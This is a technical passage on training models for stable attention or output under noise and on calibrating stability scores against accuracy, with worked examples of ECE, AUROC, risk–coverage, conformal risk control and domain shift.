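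A related method for images shows that a model can become more robust without a change in its focus. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that mistook a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker, although its focus hadn't moved. After training with a penalty on inconsistent explanations, the model classified the image correctly. The example is a single picture, and the focus comes from a separate explanation method rather than from raw attention weights.

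### Training for a stable response to noise

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* applies a penalty to the whole model's output rather than to attention. For each training input $X$, it creates a noisy copy $Y$ by keeping each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise drawing a token at random. If $M(X)_i$ is the probability the model gives to answer $i$, the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{task}} - \gamma \sum_i M(X)_i\, M(Y)_i$$

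The sum is higher when the two predictions agree. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on both inputs, the sum is 0.82, but it falls to 0.18 if the noise reverses the probabilities.

This noise is much more drastic than a synonym swap. The experiments on artificial tasks redrew between 37.5% and 47.5% of the tokens. In one task, the model had to say whether the number of ones at two or three secret positions in a string was odd. When there are two secret positions and the replacements are random zeros and ones, the noise changes the correct answer about 36% of the time, but the added term still rewards the model for giving the original answer.

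Even so, the models learned faster. On an arithmetic task, a small transformer suddenly began to do well on new examples after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. A small language model, with a vocabulary of 500 tokens, reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. Both improvements are in how soon a model reaches a given accuracy, and the results don't show that stable attention caused them.

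### Can a model satisfy the penalty by ignoring its input?

The easiest way to avoid a penalty on change is to ignore the input. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to the same answer for every input would get the highest possible agreement under noise. ART's penalty would be zero if every value vector were zero.

The usual reply is that the task loss prevents this, because a model that ignores its input can't do well on a task that depends on it. In the task with secret positions, a transformer was very stable before training and became less stable as it learned. Its stability began to fall before its performance on new examples improved. Learning this task requires the model to become more sensitive to certain digits, so too strong a penalty would presumably interfere with learning.

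Bouri and colleagues' tests of different values of $\lambda$ offer some support for the reply. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased ViT-S's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 85.2%. If the penalty were making the model ignore the images, accuracy should have fallen. But accuracy was below the ordinary model's 87.1% at every value they tried, and the penalty may have been easy to satisfy by rescaling. Their equivalent test on IMDB is hard to use because it mostly gives accuracies of about 99.7% on unaltered reviews, compared with 91.9% in the main results.

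Hu and colleagues also removed the words that received the most attention. On SST with BERT, this reduced confidence by 0.003 for the ordinary model and 0.497 for SEAT, which suggests SEAT's predictions depended on those words. The scale is uncertain because values for other models in the same table exceed 5, and a probability can't drop by more than 1.

The task loss is also a limited safeguard. It applies to the whole model, so one head can stop responding to the text if other heads still carry the information. It covers only the training data, so a shortcut such as always attending to the second city can keep both the task loss and a penalty on change low.

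The attacks on ART can't detect this kind of rigidity, because they are designed to keep the correct answer the same. A model that had become too rigid, like the image models in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments that kept their predictions after the correct label changed, would do well on them. A fairer test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, then replace "horrible" with "wonderful" as well as with "terrible". If the penalty made the model better at keeping its answer for "terrible" but worse at changing it for "wonderful", the model would have gained stability by losing sensitivity to meaning.

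## How should a stability score be calibrated against accuracy?

To calibrate a stability score, a researcher collects answers known to be right or wrong, works out how often answers with each score are right, and checks those rates on new questions. If 80% of answers with a score of 0.9 are right, a new answer with that score is given an 80% probability of being right, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. The researcher also has to check that the score improves on predictions based on the model's confidence and the question's difficulty.

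### From a score to a probability

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the task, the edits and the formula for the score.
2. Collect answers to a representative sample of questions and mark each one right or wrong.
3. Compute the stability score for each answer.
4. On part of the data, fit a map from the score to the probability of a correct answer.
5. Test the map on questions that played no part in the earlier choices.

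Changing anything in the first step changes what a given score means. For example, a score based on one edit needs a different threshold from one that takes the largest change over 27 edits. Retraining the model has the same effect. After SEAT training, attention barely moves, so a threshold chosen for the ordinary model would mark nearly every answer as stable.

The simplest map sorts the answers into bins by score and uses the share of right answers in each bin. Logistic regression instead fits a smooth curve with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

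$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b s)}}$$

With $a = -6$ and $b = 8$, a stability score $s$ of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.77, and a score of 0.7 gives 0.40. The trained probe of Ostmeier and colleagues is the same function with one coefficient per head, so it needs far more labels to fit. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If three groups of 100 answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, contain 50, 62 and 58 correct answers, it merges the last two groups and assigns both a probability of 60%.

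The bins are worth checking even when the final map is one of the curves. Heads that ignore the text have perfectly stable attention, so accuracy could well drop at the top of the scale. Bins would show the drop, but isotonic regression would flatten it and logistic regression would miss it.

For the last step, Mann and colleagues divided the data for their hidden-state probes into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for a final test, which they ran only once. If the data include several paraphrases of each question, each question's paraphrases should all go in the same part. Otherwise the map can be tested on a paraphrase of a question used to fit it.

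### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher labels each answer stable or unstable based on how much the model's attention changes when words are replaced with synonyms.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 480 | 120 | 600 | 80% |
| Unstable | 220 | 180 | 400 | 55% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The map then assigns 80% to stable answers and 55% to unstable ones. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the stable group and 5 for the unstable group, assuming the answers are independent. If the 600 stable cases were 120 questions with five paraphrases each, and the model got all five right or all five wrong for each question, the margin for the stable group would be about 7 points.

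For a flag with only two values, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the share of right answers it marks as stable and the share of wrong answers it marks as stable:

$$0.5 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{480}{700} - \frac{120}{300}\right) \approx 0.64$$

The flag is therefore better than guessing, but 120 of the 300 errors, or 40%, are stable.

### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis against the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the probabilities are accurate and below it if they are too high. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows such a diagram for Mistral-7B on data unlike its training data, with the points for medium and high confidence well below the diagonal.

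The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average gap between the two rates, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{predicted}_b\,\bigr|$$

The ECE on the 1,000 questions in the example is zero because the map uses the rates observed on those same questions, so testing the map requires new data. Suppose that in another 500 questions from the same source, 231 of 300 stable answers are right (77%), as are 114 of 200 unstable ones (57%). These rates differ from the map's by 3 and 2 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.026, which is good.

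A score can have a low ECE without being useful. Giving every one of the original 1,000 answers a probability of 70% also produces an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is lower, and therefore better, for the stability flag (0.195) than for the constant prediction (0.21). The difference is small because the flag isn't very informative.

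In real scores, too, better calibration doesn't always come with better ranking. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence scores on 11 language models. The table shows averages for three of the scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| The same, after logistic rescaling | 0.28 | 0.84 |
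| Attention score from LLM-Check | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Token probability ranks answers well, but its values are far from the actual rates of correct answers. Rescaling changes the values but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The attention score has the smallest calibration error of the three and the worst ranking, probably because it gives most answers a value near the model's average accuracy. Ranking matters most when choosing which answers a person should check, but deciding whether an 80% chance of being right is good enough requires accurate probabilities.

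### Deciding when to answer

A system can use the score to decide when to abstain, either by withholding an answer or by sending the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 30% risk, while answering only the stable cases gives 60% coverage and 20% risk. The second policy avoids 180 errors but withholds 220 correct answers.

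A score with many values allows many such policies. Sorting the answers by score and plotting the risk at each level of coverage produces a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and a lower area is better. For Kim and colleagues' fragility score, ASMI, the area was 0.133 on the simple stories of BabiQA, compared with 0.151 for answer probability. On TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, ASMI was worse, at 0.327 compared with 0.314.

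A system that has to keep its error rate below a limit can't rely on the observed rate alone, which might be low by luck. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate, which is calculated from the number of errors in a sample. They try many thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions while the bound stays under the limit. If no threshold meets the limit, the system abstains.

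In the example, 120 errors in 600 stable answers put the error rate at no more than about 23% with 95% confidence, so the stable group would pass a limit of 25% but not one of 20%. Small samples rarely pass a strict limit. Even with no errors, it takes 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

### Does the score add anything?

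The stable answers in the example may be right more often only because their questions are easier. Suppose 600 of the questions are easy and 400 are hard:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 432 of 480 right (90%) | 108 of 120 right (90%) |
| Hard | 48 of 120 right (40%) | 112 of 280 right (40%) |
| All | 480 of 600 right (80%) | 220 of 400 right (55%) |

The bottom row is the same as before, but comparing answers within each level of difficulty shows that the flag adds nothing once we know how hard a question is. For questions without a difficulty rating, a researcher can estimate difficulty from the share of other models that answer correctly, or sample several answers to each question and test whether the right ones are more stable than the wrong ones.

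Calibration metrics can't detect when a score fails to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and scored every answer only by its question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question received the same score. The scores still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Answer length can also mislead by affecting both the score and the marking. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic ways of marking answers. Length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness when the marking relied on word overlap with a reference answer, but it ranked last when a language model did the marking.

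Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 70% of each are right. A score that flags the short ones as stable is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the marking rule wrongly rejects 100 of the right long answers because of their wording. Then 350 of the 600 answers marked right are stable, and 150 of the 400 marked wrong are. The AUROC rises to 0.60, and collecting more data marked by the same rule won't correct this error.

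Santilli and colleagues also had four people judge each of 450 answers, and found that the verdicts of model judges matched the human ones most closely. They recommend using a model as judge, but only after checking its verdicts against human ones on the same task. The judge should also be a different model from the one that produces the score, since the two might make the same errors.

The score should then be tested for whether it improves on predictions made from the model's own confidence. A researcher splits the questions into, say, five folds and fits two logistic regressions on four of them. One predicts correctness from answer probability, entropy, length and difficulty, and the other uses the same inputs plus the stability score. The researcher compares their predictions on the fifth fold, then repeats the process until each fold has served as the test. ASMI added little in a test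 of this kind. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on SQuAD with a different random choice of heads to remove, the AUROC of the remaining signal fell from 0.550 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing. Tests of any score that involves random edits should also be repeated with different random choices.

A score should also change when the meaning changes. The paired edits described earlier test whether attention follows the evidence when it moves. In a related test, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared how much each score differed between answers with different meanings and between answers with the same meaning. On their scale, where 0 means the score differs no more when the meaning changes, the attention score got 0.02 to 0.05 on four datasets, while asking the model whether its answer was true got 0.18 to 0.28. The attention score also hardly varied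 between equivalent answers, so it seemed stable mostly because it didn't respond to the answer.

These checks don't show whether attention was on the right tokens. Measuring this requires a separate test with marked evidence. For example, annotators could mark the evidence for 200 of the stable answers, and the researcher could count attention as accurate if at least half of it falls on the marked tokens.

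| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the evidence | 108 | 12 |
| Attention elsewhere | 52 | 28 |

The answer is right in 160 of the 200 cases, which matches the predicted 80%. Attention is on the evidence in only 120, or 60%. A researcher who read the calibrated 80% as the chance that the model had used the right evidence would overestimate that chance by 20 points.

### When the domain changes

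Suppose the researcher now takes the flag to a new domain, for instance from general knowledge to law.

| | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers right | 480 of 600 (80%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Unstable answers right | 220 of 400 (55%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error with the original rates | 0 | 0.30 |

The flag ranks answers almost as well as before, so the AUROC doesn't reveal that the 80% figure is now wrong. Anyone who still relies on that figure will expect 480 right answers among the stable cases and get 300.

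*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 13.8% of the time with its original threshold and 86.8% of the time with a threshold chosen for the benchmark. These figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that the original threshold put nearly every case in one class and the new one put nearly every case in the other. If so, the new threshold raised accuracy without showing that the probe could still tell the two classes apart.

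If the ranking still holds in the new domain, a few labels from that domain can correct the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which about 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. In the example, a few labels can be enough because one number approximately corrects both probabilities. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Between the two domains, they fall from 1.39 to 0 for stable answers and from 0.20 to −1.10 for unstable ones. Both drops are close to 1.35, and subtracting 1.35 from the original log-odds gives probabilities of 51% and 24%, close to the actual 50% and 25%.

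Suppose 30 of the 50 new labels are for stable answers, and 15 of those answers are right. Based on those 30 labels alone, the stable group's accuracy is 50%, give or take 18 points. Estimating a shared drop from all 50 labels reduces the margin to about 14 points, but assumes that accuracy in both groups fell together. Both margins are too wide for fine decisions, but narrow enough to rule out the old 80%. Accuracy is harder to estimate when fewer answers are right. The models in *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, got only about 5% of questions right on one unfamiliar benchmark, so a sample of 50 would contain about two or three right answers.

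Temperature scaling, a popular correction method, divides all the log-odds by one positive number, so it can move probabilities towards or away from 50% but not across it. In the example, it couldn't bring the unstable group down from 55% to 25%. *Have I Seen Enough?* points out that temperature scaling can't change accuracy at a fixed threshold. The paper's own recalibration helped only when the share of positive cases had changed, and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse.

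Recalibration can't fix a score that ranks answers poorly in a new domain. HeadEntropy's trained probe ranked answers much less well on datasets it hadn't trained on. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), where models picked out names in financial text, the AUROC of one confidence score fell from 0.764 to 0.637 as the text became less familiar. A more complex calibration map may make the problem worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another. It is therefore worth estimating the AUROC in the new domain before refitting anything, although 50 labels give only a rough estimate.

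Some methods need no new labels but rely on assumptions instead. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts a strong model's probabilities using a weaker model that is better calibrated, which helps only if the weaker model's calibration holds in the new domain. Other methods use how often the score passes its threshold to estimate how the share of right answers has changed. If the shift has made the threshold itself unreliable, as in *Have I Seen Enough?*, the estimate is unreliable too.

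### Wider answers and abstention

When a probability is uncertain, a system can give a less specific answer. Conformal prediction uses labelled data to produce a set of candidate answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated on one exam subject and tested on another, and found that the standard method missed its target rate for some pairs of subjects. Adjusting for the shift brought the rate much closer to 90% and kept the sets small enough to use.

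The other option is to abstain more often, though the error limit may no longer hold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules in nine shifted environments with a 10% error limit. One system answered 37.9% of inputs. Its error rate averaged 6.4% but exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests, so an average below the limit doesn't guarantee that the limit holds in each environment.

Abstention helps less as the text becomes less familiar to the model. In the financial study, answering only the most trusted 40% of familiar sentences cut the share with errors from 34.3% to below 2%. On somewhat unfamiliar text, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, and only when the model answered few sentences. On very unfamiliar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores separated out a usefully large group of error-free sentences. The model would have to improve before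 it could safely answer more than a few sentences of this kind.

A shift can also be a change in the mix of familiar questions. In the table of easy and hard questions, stable answers are right 80% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on hard questions, so a user who asks mainly hard ones gets far more errors than the calibration predicts. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of groups, a single threshold for all groups exceeded the error limit for at least one group in 47% of trials.

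They instead set a separate threshold for each group and require stronger evidence for each one, because every extra group is another chance to pass by luck. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group needs 44 answers without an error to meet a 10% error limit, compared with 29 for a single group. On one set of science questions, two of their three models stayed within the limit in every trial, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same method led one of those models to abstain from every question.

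### What a calibrated score can't do

A calibrated probability of 80% describes a group of answers. All 600 stable answers in the example get this probability, including the 120 that are wrong, and the flag doesn't distinguish those from the other 480. The probability also depends on how we group the answers. Stable answers are right 80% of the time overall, but stable answers to hard questions are right only 40% of the time. Both rates are correct, but for a hard question the second is more useful if there are enough labels to estimate it.

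Labeling more answers makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't make any answer more likely to be right. For example, Mann and colleagues found that unanimous answers were 90.8% accurate, and the 95% interval for that figure is 88.4% to 92.8%. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but about one unanimous answer in eleven would still be wrong. Mann and colleagues also warn against treating even an AUROC of 0.95 as proof that an answer is correct.
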